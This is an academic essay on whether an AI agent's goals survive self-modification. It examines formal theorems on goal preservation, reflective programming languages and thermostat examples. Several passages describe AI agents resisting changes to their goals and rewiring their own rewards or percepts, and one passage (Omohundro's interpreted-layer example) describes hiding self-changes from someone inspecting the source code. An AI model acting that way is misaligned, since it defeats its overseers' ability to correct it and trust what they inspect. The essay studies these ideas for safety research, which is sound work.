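# Whether Goal Stability under Self-Modification Depends on the Level of Description

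## What does it mean to rewrite oneself and keep one's goals?

Goal stability under self-modification is the question of whether an agent that can change its own program keeps pursuing the goals it had before the change. People who work on artificial intelligence worry that a machine that improves itself might drift away from what its designers intended or, conversely, that it might hold on to a badly chosen goal and resist correction. Both worries assume that one can tell when a machine has changed, which depends on what one counts as the machine. Suppose a program overwrites one of its own numbers. One observer might say that the machine altered itself, while another might say that a fixed processor read and wrote some data according to its circuitry. The observers agree on the physical facts but draw the boundary between the machine and its data in different places. A level of description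 sets that boundary by specifying which states and rules count as the machine and treating everything else as data, substrate or environment.

The choice of level of description matters mainly because agents are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of such agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, interacts with it only through the screen and controller, and can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy acts in a world that contains her and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it. She can therefore improve herself, but has to ask how she can be sure of preserving her original goals when she does. The survey also lists the open problem of how to hold several models of one world at different levels of description and move between them. Since Emmy is part of the world, that problem extends to her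 models of herself.

### Programs, policies and goals

A program is a text of instructions. An interpreter is a program or device that reads another program and carries it out, and the same text can do different things under different interpreters. (In some programming languages a running program can even alter the interpreter that runs it.)

Theories of rational agents mostly ignore both and start from the policy, a function from the history of actions and observations to the next action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) writes the policy as `π : (A × E)* → A`, where A is the set of actions, E is the set of possible percepts from the environment, and the star means sequences of any finite length. A utility function scores histories or outcomes, and is the usual formal stand-in for a goal. The paper's utility function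 gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the value of a whole future is `u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …`, where each h is the history up to that step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives earlier scores more weight than later ones.

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to the part of itself that determines how it acts at the chosen level of description. Authors differ over which part that is. For Everitt and colleagues, it is the policy. Each action in their model consists of a move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next move. They add that programs are a natural choice for these names, with an interpreter mapping each program to its policy. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) instead models an agent's updates as transformations of programs. The two definitions differ when an agent rewrites its code without changing what the code does, because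 its program changes but its policy stays the same.

The successor is the agent that exists after a rewrite, whether the old agent edited itself in place or built a new one. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change its goals or its way of deciding, even if it could. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent stable "in some regard" if it will construct only successors that think similarly in that regard. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that goal, because it builds only other agents that care about paperclips. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold, is not reflectively stable. It would approve of another satisficer as its successor, but it might equally approve of a maximiser, because it would expect the maximiser to clear the threshold too. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen,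 Henry and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the idea to the safeguards that an AI would leave switched on if it could disable them.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) gives the best-known reason to expect goals to survive self-modification. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

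An agent picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best. Changing its own software is one action it can choose, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards. If the agent gave itself another goal, its successor would work towards that goal instead. By the standard of the present goal, this is normally worse than having a successor that keeps the present goal, so the agent leaves its goal alone. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, gives the example of an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. Its successor would actively work against the original goal.

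The argument does not require the goal to be good. It applies equally to winning at chess, Omohundro's other example, and to counting grains of sand.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated the argument as "goal-content integrity" and restricted it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely drop and replace its subgoals as it learns more. This restriction is often hard to apply because someone has to say which of an agent's aims are final.

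An agent can have reason to change even its final goals, and Omohundro gave three examples. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by scoring the total time during which the function stored inside the agent has the value zero, in which case the agent does best to overwrite the stored function. The function might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting rarely used portions. Or an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate even at harm to itself, and reveal this desire to deter its adversary. Bostrom adds that other parties may have preferences about an agent's goals which the agent has reason to satisfy or frustrate, and that an agent may have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate.

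Omohundro traced all three of his exceptions to the physical existence of a utility function in the world, which ties them to a level of description. A goal held in memory takes up storage and can be shown to an enemy, but a goal that an observer merely infers from a machine's behavior takes up no storage because it isn't stored anywhere.

### A thermostat in four cases

The smallest useful example is a thermostat. Its program consists of one heating rule, "if the temperature is below 20, turn the heater on; otherwise turn it off", which an interpreter in the casing carries out. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot that fires a laser at anything that looks blue, and argues that even the robot's name is a mistake, because it only follows its program and people read the goal of minimising blue into its behaviour. The same may be true of the thermostat, so "goal" here means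 only the target that an observer would infer at a given level of description.

Now let four things happen, each to a separate copy.

(a) *The nightly edit.* A second line of the program changes the 20 in the heating rule to 25 at nightfall and back to 20 at dawn.

(b) *The rewording.* The program replaces "if the temperature is below 20" with "if 20 is above the temperature".

(c) *The reversed interpreter.* The text stays as it was. The manufacturer swaps in a faulty interpreter that treats "below" as "above".

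(d) *The two-part rule.* The heating rule has read "below 20 by day, below 25 by night" since installation, and the program makes no edits.

Three observers watch the machine, each at a different level. To the first, who looks at the program text, the machine is the string of instructions, and the goal is what the heating rule states in ordinary English. To the second, who looks at the program and its interpreter, the machine is the pair, and the goal is what the heating rule does when that interpreter runs it. To the third, who never opens the casing, the machine is a function from the history of clock and temperature readings to "on" or "off", and the goal is the schedule of temperatures that the function tracks.

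| Case | Program text | Program plus interpreter | Input-output behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nightly edit | Machine changed; goal changed | Machine changed; goal changed | Machine same; goal same |
| (b) Rewording | Machine changed; goal same | Machine changed; goal same | Machine same; goal same |
| (c) Reversed interpreter | Machine same; goal same | Machine changed; goal changed | Machine changed; goal changed |
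| (d) Two-part rule | Machine same; goal same | Machine same; goal same | Machine same; goal same |

Thermostat (a), which edits its heating rule each night, and thermostat (d), which has a fixed two-part rule, produce the same heating in every room at every hour. The claim that (a) changed its goal at sunset while (d) kept its goal is therefore about how the two work inside, and temperature readings can't support it. The table's entry for (a) is also open to dispute at the level of the program text. The line that overwrites the rule was there from the start, so a reader who takes the whole program as the statement of the goal will find "20 by day, 25 by night" in both thermostats and no change in either. The table treats only the heating rule as the goal, which is a natural choice but an additional one to the choice of level.

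Whether a system's behaviour has changed also depends on what counts as input. If an outside observer cannot see the clock and counts only the current temperature as input, both thermostats seem to change at nightfall, because at 22 degrees the heater is off in the afternoon and on at midnight. Everitt and colleagues make the corresponding point about Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. The program's map from its current state to an action changes as it learns, but in their framework this is not a modification, because the program follows a single policy defined on whole histories.

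A technician who checks the thermostat by comparing its program with yesterday's copy will raise an alarm over the harmless rewording and miss the reversed interpreter, which leaves a room at 18 degrees cold and makes a room at 22 steadily hotter. A tenant with only a thermometer will complain about the reversed interpreter and not the rewording. Case (c) is also not self-modification, since the manufacturer made the change. If the thermostat had installed the new interpreter itself, the act would count as self-modification for an observer of the program and interpreter together, but not for an observer of the program text alone. And if the update came in through a network port, an outside observer could list it among the inputs and go back to describing one unchanged function.

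However, all three observers agree that the goal stayed the same in the rewording and the two-part rule, so whether a verdict depends on the level of description has to be established case by case.

Omohundro's lecture contains another example of the same split. He argues that if designers try to prevent self-improvement by giving a system a kind of revulsion to changing its own source code, the system will treat the revulsion as a problem to solve. One solution is to build an interpreted layer on top of its basic code and make the changes there. Someone inspecting the source code would find it intact, because the changes that mattered would be in what the inspector had classified as data.

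### Extension and intension

A program can be reworded without changing its behaviour. Computer scientists call a view of what a program computes extensional and a view of how it is written intensional. The distinction goes back to Frege's separation of reference from sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. Kavvos (2016), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality*, compares the extensional view to treating a program as a black box and the intensional view to treating it as a white box.

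*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) arranges several kinds of sameness between programs on a scale. By the loosest standard, two programs are equal if no observation can tell them apart. A stricter standard also requires them to use similar resources. The strictest requires identical text, and some computer viruses work at this level, acting on patterns of code regardless of what the infected program is for. The reworded thermostat meets the loosest standard but not the strictest. Whether it meets the middle one depends on whether the new comparison takes longer to run. Kavvos concludes that the choice of what to call extensional is "entirely up to us" and depends on what we wish to study.

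In the 2016 paper's framework, intensional equality always implies extensional equality, meaning that things built the same way do the same thing. For program texts, this holds only when the same interpreter runs both. Two thermostat programs with identical text can heat in opposite conditions if one of them runs on the reversed interpreter.

### Changing, changing goals, and choosing to change

The thermostat example separates three questions that discussions of goal stability tend to conflate: whether the agent changed, whether its goal changed, and whether the agent would choose the change.

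The rewording already separates a change in the agent from a change in its goal, at least for anyone who looks at text. Some ways of counting agents would remove that distinction. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents, which could copy themselves, swap memories and download skills, might be better told apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A successor with a different final goal would then be a different agent by definition, so the same agent could never change its final goal.

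The thermostat doesn't compare futures, so we can't ask whether it would choose a change. Omohundro's argument does apply to a planner that compares them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes that argument, denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Once it abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing in this way.

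The online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* focused on the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to keep it. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants to paint, so she doesn't. One critic argued that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still had the goal and keeping it was a necessary means to a blue wall. The paper answers that the usual duty to secure one's means does not apply when the missing means is the goal itself. Rhyss also granted in the discussion that preserving a goal normally makes success more likely; the paper claims only that giving a goal up breaks no rule of instrumental reason.

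The disagreement is over which utility function to use in evaluating the future. Let V₀ be the agent's present function, V₁, V₂ and so on the functions it will have later, and s₁, s₂ and so on the states that follow. An agent that maximises the expected value of `V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …` has a reason to press the button. An agent that maximises `V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …` has no such reason, and would do best to give itself a goal that any state satisfies. Everitt and colleagues prove theorems that formalise this contrast. Marian's critic is right by construction about agents of the first kind, but the timing problem does establish that knowing an agent "has a goal" isn't enough to tell which kind it is. It is also not obvious that either sum captures how a reasonable agent should treat changes it foresees in its own tastes. Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, argues that the standard rules of decision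 theory give no adequate general answer for such cases, and proposes a new one.

Even with V₀ as judge, the level of description still matters. Suppose a planner's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees by day and 25 by night, and it controls a heating routine that can store only one number. It will overwrite that number every evening, as Omohundro's argument implies, because the edit serves its current goal. An observer who takes the number for the goal will see the agent abandon its goal each evening and recover it each morning, which seems to contradict the argument. If the planner's goal were instead 20 degrees at all hours, it would refuse to make the same edit. We can use the argument to predict what an agent will protect only after we specify where in the machine its goal is.

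## What do the theorems on goal preservation treat as the agent?

A proof that an agent keeps its goals must first define the agent, and that definition determines where the goal is located. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its present utility function. The mathematics is sound, but how it applies to a physical machine depends on the definitions chosen at the start.

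### Choosing the next policy by name

In the usual model of an agent and its environment, the agent never changes. Everitt and colleagues let it change by giving each action two parts, a move and the name of the next policy, written `aₜ = (mₜ, pₜ₊₁)`. A map ι (iota) turns the name into the policy itself, so `πₜ₊₁ = ι(pₜ₊₁)`. The agent chooses the name before it sees the percept its move produces. To stay the same, it names its current policy again.

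The names are there for a mathematical reason. If every policy had its own name, there would be at least as many actions as policies. But a policy assigns an action to every possible history, and there are more ways of doing that than there are actions, by Cantor's argument that a set has more subsets than members. Some policies must therefore lack names. If the names are programs and ι is an interpreter, most policies have no name, since there are only countably many programs and uncountably many policies. The agent can still act well, because a name for an optimal policy can always be added, as the paper also shows.

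In a second version of the model, the action determines the next utility function instead, and the next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. Both versions are designed to exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any available change at any step. If an agent with unlimited opportunities to modify itself refrains from harmful changes, one with fewer should too.

Both versions also assume "modification independence". The utility function scores moves and percepts but ignores which names the agent chose, and the agent's beliefs about the next percept ignore the names as well. The agent therefore gets no penalty for rewriting itself, so any reluctance to do so has to come from the expected results. The assumption also means the environment cannot respond to the agent's code. The paper describes the assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have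 some integrity.

### Three ways to value a future

An agent that can change itself needs a way to value futures in which it has changed. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to do this. Here, h′ is the history after the next move and percept, E is the expected value over percepts, and `V^π(h′)` is the value of what follows if policy π determines the actions.

- Hedonistic: `E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ·V^π(h′)]`. The agent scores each step by the utility function it will have by then.
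- Ignorant: `E[uₜ(h′) + γ·V^π(h′)]`. The agent scores everything by its present function, and predicts its future actions as though its present policy will choose them.
- Realistic: `E[uₜ(h′) + γ·V^πₜ₊₁(h′)]`. The agent scores everything by its present function, and predicts its future actions from the policy that it has just named.

Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Its utility is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with "always 1". For illustration, suppose the discount γ is 0.9, honest play earns 0.6 per step, and rewards fall to 0.1 per step once the agent has switched and plays carelessly. The agent makes the switch alongside an ordinary move, so that step still earns 0.6. A steady utility of x per step is worth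 `x/(1 − 0.9)`, or 10x.

| Value function | Future scored by | Actions predicted from | Value of switching | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Next utility function | Present policy | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present utility function | Policy just named | 1.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step and switches. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as it does now, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent foresees one good step and then careless play, worth `0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5`, and declines to switch. The score of 0.1 for careless play is an assumption, because an agent for which every move scores 1 has no reason to prefer bad chess to good and might go on playing well by luck.

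### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 in the paper shows that always choosing the function "always 1" is an optimal policy for hedonistic agents. No future can be worth more than `1/(1 − γ)`, and this policy attains that value. According to the paper, the same result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will act.

According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Two policies that differ only in which successor they name after one particular history have equal value, because the ignorant calculation does not take into account what the named successor would do, and by modification independence nothing else depends on the name. The agent therefore has no incentive to modify itself, but it may do so by accident and damage itself.

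People cite Theorem 16 for goal preservation. If the first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic standard, then whatever percepts arrive, the policy in force at any later time chooses an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one π₁ would have chosen: `Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))`, where Q₁ is the realistic value of an action after history h. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the policy in force acts optimally but names a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability, so the flaw lowers the expected value of the present action. The agent could have made the same move in the world and named π₁ instead, at no loss, so its action was not optimal, which contradicts the supposition.

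The paper acknowledges that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since realistic value is the expected utility measured by the original utility function. The theorem also shows that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only harmless modifications, such as adopting a program that finds equally good moves in less time.

The guarantee holds only on-policy, for histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor may therefore contain instructions to play terribly in positions that its earlier moves have ruled out. Within the model those instructions never run, so someone who only watches the games would see no fault. An engineer who reads the successor's code could still find them and conclude that something had gone wrong with its goal.

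The theorems also depend heavily on the premise that the agent is optimal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that choose actions within some margin ε of the best. Discounting shrinks the present weight of a distant disaster, so such an agent may accept a successor that will fail badly later. The worst-case loss at step t is `min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))`. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67. By contrast, an agent that optimises perfectly but has a utility function wrong by the same margin loses at most `2ε/(1−γ)`, or 0.2, however long it runs.

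### What the agent in the model cannot change

The agent can choose any name, but it cannot alter ι, which gives the names their meaning. If the names are programs, the agent can rewrite its program any number of times, but the interpreter stays the same. The model does not include changes of interpreter, like the one that reversed the thermostat.

One can extend the model to include the interpreter by defining a name as a pair of a program and an interpreter, and the new ι as the hardware that runs the pair. The agent can now rewrite its interpreter and the theorem applies again, but the hardware is now fixed. Repeating this step moves the fixed part further down without removing it, because something has to turn the agent's last choice into behaviour.

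In the model, the agent can pair any move with any name, so it never has to give up a good move to keep its policy. The proof of Theorem 16 relies on this. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) instead places the reward function in the state of the world, where ordinary actions can affect it. A realistic agent in that setting still has an incentive to preserve its function, because actions that change it receive lower scores, but in some of the paper's simulations the agent fails to preserve it.

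The utility function is also distinct from its inputs. The realistic chess agent will refuse to set its utility to "always 1", but it may reprogram the chessboard to report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this but do not count it as self-modification, because it changes the agent's percept, not its utility function.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled that possibility as a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's observations using a program the agent supplies. They argue that a reinforcement learner will use the box no later than when it assigns the box's existence a probability above `1/(2 − r̄)`, where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. For an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. The box is part of the environment in their model, so an agent that uses it does not change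 itself. Using the box would count as self-modification if the agent were defined to include the last stage of sensory processing.

### A learner that changes at every step, or never

The choice of names most clearly affects Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each combination of state and action. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. It then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Large systems replace the table with the weights of a neural network.

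Everitt and colleagues do not count these updates as self-modification, since the history so far fixes what the table contains.

Their definitions allow another description of the same learner. In this description, every possible table is a name, and ι assigns to each table a policy that updates the table with the latest percept, chooses a move from the updated table, and names the updated table as the next policy. The update has to happen inside the policy because the agent names its next policy before the next percept arrives. If we ignore the random moves that such learners make to explore, the learner makes exactly the same moves as before, but it adopts a new policy at every step that changes a number in its table.

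Theorem 16's premise of modification independence still holds under the second description, provided that rewards depend on the moves and not on the table. Its premise of optimality fails, because the learner updates its table by a fixed rule of arithmetic, without comparing the futures that different tables would bring, and its early tables lead to bad play. The learner was not optimal under the first description either, but there the theorem's conclusion held trivially, since an agent with only one policy always acts as well as its first policy would. Under the second description the conclusion is usually false, because after a thousand games the learner's table gives better moves than its first table would in the same positions. The equation that expresses goal preservation therefore holds at one level of description and fails at the other, although the learner has only got better at earning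 the same reward.

Redescription causes no such trouble for an agent that does meet the premise. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues pair every self-modifying policy with a "world policy", a single function from past moves and percepts to the next move, and prove that the two have the same expected utility. Dividing a perfect optimiser into named stages, or merging those stages, therefore cannot make it less than optimal on the course it actually takes. The choice of description matters only for agents that fall short of perfect optimisation, which in practice means all of them. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent as deteriorating through self-modification, but that agent also has a world policy, and described that way it had a delayed flaw from the start.

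*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists Q-learning among the methods that violate one of the theorem's conditions, that the agent can predict how self-modifications will affect its future policy. This does not contradict the 2016 remark, which is about the learner's routine updates. The condition concerns changes the agent might cause through its actions, such as damage to its own circuits. Like the ignorant agent, a Q-learner values each action as though the best action will follow, whatever it will actually do next.

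Other authors have had to decide whether learning counts as change. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved under certain assumptions that an agent never changes its policy function, which seems to imply that it will never improve its predictions. Hibbard answered that the agent learns by looking back over its history, which the framework already includes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as altering the components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making, including its update rule. By that definition, new numbers in the Q-learner's table would presumably not count as self-modification, but a new rule for updating them would. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) includes even the computational substrate among the things that can change. But it still uses a "modification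 map" from the current learner and its evidence to the next learner, and that map takes the place of ι.

### Every policy is optimal for some utility function

In the standard model without self-modification, any policy π is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one π would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. Everitt and colleagues use this construction to show that an agent able to change only its utility function can still bring about any change in its future policy by adopting the matching function.

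The same construction makes "the goal changed" a weak statement about behaviour. If the hedonistic chess agent plays properly for forty moves, finds the bug, and plays carelessly from then on, all its moves still follow from one function of the history, so some utility function gives 1 for exactly those moves. Judged by that function, the agent pursued a single goal throughout with perfect success. If another agent simply starts to open with a different pawn, its old policy is optimal for one tailor-made function and its new policy for another, so an observer could say that its goal changed, though it still plays to win. Behaviour also doesn't single out one function as the right one, because every policy is optimal for "always 1".

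"The goal changed" has a definite meaning again once we restrict which functions count as goals. In the version of the model where the agent picks its next utility function, the goal is the function the agent uses to compare its options. Which function it uses is a fact about its internal workings, and altering that function changes the agent's choices wherever it changes the ranking of the options. Altering a tailor-made function has no such effect, because that function only lists what the agent does anyway.

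The difference has practical consequences for agents designed to learn their goals from experience. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the utility function itself changes as such an agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges the change by its present function. A designer could instead write a single function of the whole history, in which evidence about what people want affects the score. That agent would have no such motive, though for a while the two might act alike, and an observer might describe both as revising their aims.

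### Putting the agent's code into the world

Hibbard, and separately Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, used models close to the 2016 one but drew the boundary around the agent differently. In Hibbard's version, a policy function takes a history and returns an action and the next policy function. The proof that the agent never modifies itself assumes a constant discount, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and a rule that the agent changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues observe that the result also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent is always indifferent, so the strict-improvement rule alone keeps it from changing.

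Hibbard also remarked that earlier authors had let agents rewrite their programs but not the "unalterable program execution hardware" that ran them. This was true of Orseau and Ring's agents and of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Hibbard's framework also leaves out the agent's physical implementation, though Hibbard mentions that an agent might modify that implementation to gain computing power.

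Orseau and Ring relaxed these restrictions in stages. In a companion to their paper on the delusion box, they gave the environment read-only access to the agent's code, which is already enough to break modification independence. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment that Ring and Orseau discuss, in which an agent can obtain an extremely high reward only by making itself unable to act any further. In the chess example, suppose that the environment reads the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 per step forever once the agent has replaced itself with a program that resigns every game. A realistic agent values this option at `0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6`, against 6 for staying as it is, so it makes the replacement. Its utility function is still the latest reward, so by that measure it has kept its goal, although a spectator would see that it has stopped trying to win.

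In the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and write the agent's code. They define a "survival agent", which receives utility 1 as long as its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. Its goal is defined at the level of the program text, so even a rewording that left its behavior unchanged would reduce its utility to 0. They argue that a reinforcement learner with a delusion box can behave exactly like this agent. In the special case they examine, the box gives maximum reward as long as the learner's code remains to operate it, and the only other possible program is a "simpleton" that earns nothing. The same policy therefore maximizes reward and preserves the code, so an observer could not tell from the agent's actions which goal its designers gave it.

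Even here, an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the code. The agent's memory can also be outside the environment or part of it. The 2016 theorems assume that every policy receives the true history, whereas Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider an environment that can modify what the agent remembers. An agent with altered memories may act differently without having chosen a new policy.

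Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went furthest. In the first of their two models, the agent proposes its next policy and the environment returns the policy that the agent will actually have. In the second, the environment also carries out the agent's computations, and the separate exchange of actions and percepts disappears. The value of a sequence of agent states is then

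`V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ·u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]`

where the sum runs over the possible next states, ρ gives the environment's probabilities and γₜ is a weight for step t. The designers choose only the initial program π₁, subject to a limit on its length.

The paper notes that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear after the first step. From then on, πₜ may describe only the part of the world that the utility function scores. One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple local rules, in which the agent scores 1 while a certain "heart" pattern survives. The pattern may drift away from the cells where the agent began.

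Orseau and Ring add that the agent need not contain any representation of the utility function. The goal in this model cannot drift, because it is the standard by which the designers chose π₁. The contents of the window may later score badly by that standard, but whether the agent has then changed its goal depends on what counts as the agent. Orseau and Ring raise that question and offer the initial program, the utility function and the discount as possible answers, but do not choose between them.

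AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out that an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework would treat its future versions as part of the environment, and would have to establish that they will behave well before it rewrites itself. It could then use the same method to evaluate a radical redesign and a decision to leave its code unchanged.

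Whether a machine can modify itself can depend on its wiring. *AIXItl* is a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. According to *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, it cannot modify itself if its output register is connected directly to its motor channel.

### Whether a fixed level is a defect

A defender of the theorems can reply that any proof about a machine must specify the machine. Theorem 16 does not cover interpreters or altered memories, but it holds for the agent it defines, whether or not any real machine matches that agent exactly. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) gives a more general reason to expect some part of the agent to stay fixed. Modification is something one thing does to another, so whatever does the modifying must stay unmodified at least while the change takes place.

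The reply is correct, and it shows that even a better theorem would need a level of description. But Perrier requires only that something stay fixed during each change, while Theorem 16 assumes that the same ι stays fixed through all of them. A machine could meet the first condition but not the second if it used its hardware to replace its interpreter, then used the new interpreter to reconfigure its hardware.

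The defence also leaves the user to find the right level of description for a given machine. Tětek and colleagues list the separation of agent and environment among their assumptions, and say that self-modification may not be definable without it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, describes the formal results on self-modification as conditional on assumptions about utility preservation, bounded rationality and reasoning about successors. To apply Theorem 16 to the chess agent, an engineer would have to show, among other things, that nothing the agent can type into the text interface reaches the interpreter. The bug that let the agent overwrite its utility function is a reason to doubt this.

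## How do programming languages separate a program from what runs it?

In the theorems on goal preservation, an agent can rewrite its program but not the interpreter that runs it. Since the early 1980s, researchers have built programming languages without this restriction. A running program in these languages can inspect and change itself, including the rules by which it runs, an ability known as computational reflection. The languages are small enough that researchers can state exactly what each change does, so they are a good test of whether "the machine rewrote itself" has a single meaning.

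### An interpreter written in its own language

A programmer can write an interpreter for a language in that same language. Most research on the subject uses Lisp, a family of languages in which brackets enclose a function followed by its arguments, so that `(+ 1 2)` gives 3. Lisp programs are lists, which are also the data they process, so a Lisp interpreter written in Lisp can be very short. As it runs a program, the interpreter keeps track of the expression it is evaluating, the environment (a table of what each name stands for) and the continuation (what the computation will do with the result).

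*Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982) explains that such an interpreter is called "meta-circular" because it operates on programs ("meta") but cannot define its own language ("circular"). Another processor must already be running it, and a reader must already know the language to tell what it will do. If P is the processor that actually runs the language and M is the text of the meta-circular interpreter, then `P(M) ≃ P`, meaning that P running M behaves just as P does alone.

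This equivalence holds only for whole computations. If a program running under M executes a `QUIT` instruction, that program stops but M does not. The essay *3-lisp*, which accompanies a modern port of Smith's code, illustrates the separation with machine code. Suppose an interpreter for a chip's instructions runs on the same kind of chip, and the program under it uses a register called R0. The interpreter has to store that register's contents somewhere, but typically not in its own R0. So the question "what is in R0?" has two correct answers, one for the program and one for the interpreter.

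### An endless tower of interpreters

An ordinary meta-circular interpreter gives the program it runs no access to the interpreter's state. Smith designed the language 3-Lisp to provide that access. In 3-Lisp, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs the user's program, another copy runs that interpreter, and so on without end, forming a reflective tower. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, and the interpreter's interpreter is at level 2. These levels are parts of one system, whereas choosing a level of description means choosing which of those parts to count as the machine.

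A program reaches the level above it by calling a reflective procedure. While the body of an ordinary procedure runs at the level of the code that called it, the body of a reflective procedure runs one level higher, as if it were part of the interpreter. It receives the argument expressions, the environment and the continuation that the interpreter was using at the time of the call.

Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, use this technique to define `quote`, an operation that returns its argument without evaluating it. An ordinary function cannot do this because the interpreter evaluates its arguments first. In their language, Brown, the body of the new procedure is `(lambda (e r k) (k (car e)))`. It passes the first item in the list of unevaluated arguments, e, to the continuation k, and does not use the environment r.

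They call the upward step reification, which turns the contents of the interpreter's registers into data that a program can handle. The reverse step, which they call reflection, installs an expression, an environment and a continuation as the interpreter's new state. Usage varies, and *3-lisp* notes that most people now say "reification" for what Smith called "reflection".

Smith wanted the code that inspects an interpreter to be open to inspection too, so one extra level was not enough. The resulting endless regress is harmless because it contains only a finite amount of information. Above some level, every interpreter is a standard copy running another standard copy. The designers know how a standard copy behaves, so they need to build a level only when a program does something unusual there.

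### When a self-description counts

Any program can store a description of itself, even an outdated one. In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), Maes requires more of a reflective system, which must be causally connected to itself. A system is causally connected to what it represents if a change in either one produces a corresponding change in the other. Maes's example is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves.

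Smith illustrates this requirement with a debugging tool. The tool goes up a level, changes the value of a variable in an unfinished procedure, and alters the continuation so that a result will skip the procedure that would normally receive it. When the tool drops back down, the interpreter must continue from the altered structures, not from its earlier state. If a language let the tool edit a copy and then resumed from the original, it would support inspection but not reflection.

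The earlier thermostat meets only half of Maes's condition. If someone changes the 20 in its heating rule to 25, the heating changes. But when the manufacturer fits the reversed interpreter, the heating changes and the text of the rule stays the same. The text is therefore not a causally connected description of what the thermostat does, although it looks like one as long as nobody changes the interpreter.

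3-Lisp meets the condition by using the same text to describe the interpreter to a program and, officially, to run that program, so the description and the interpreter cannot differ. Maes calls this procedural reflection. Its drawback is that the same text must be both easy to reason about and efficient to run. In the alternative, declarative reflection, the system contains statements about itself, such as a limit on how long its computation may take, and the interpreter must somehow satisfy them. Maes considered it an open question how far such systems could be built.

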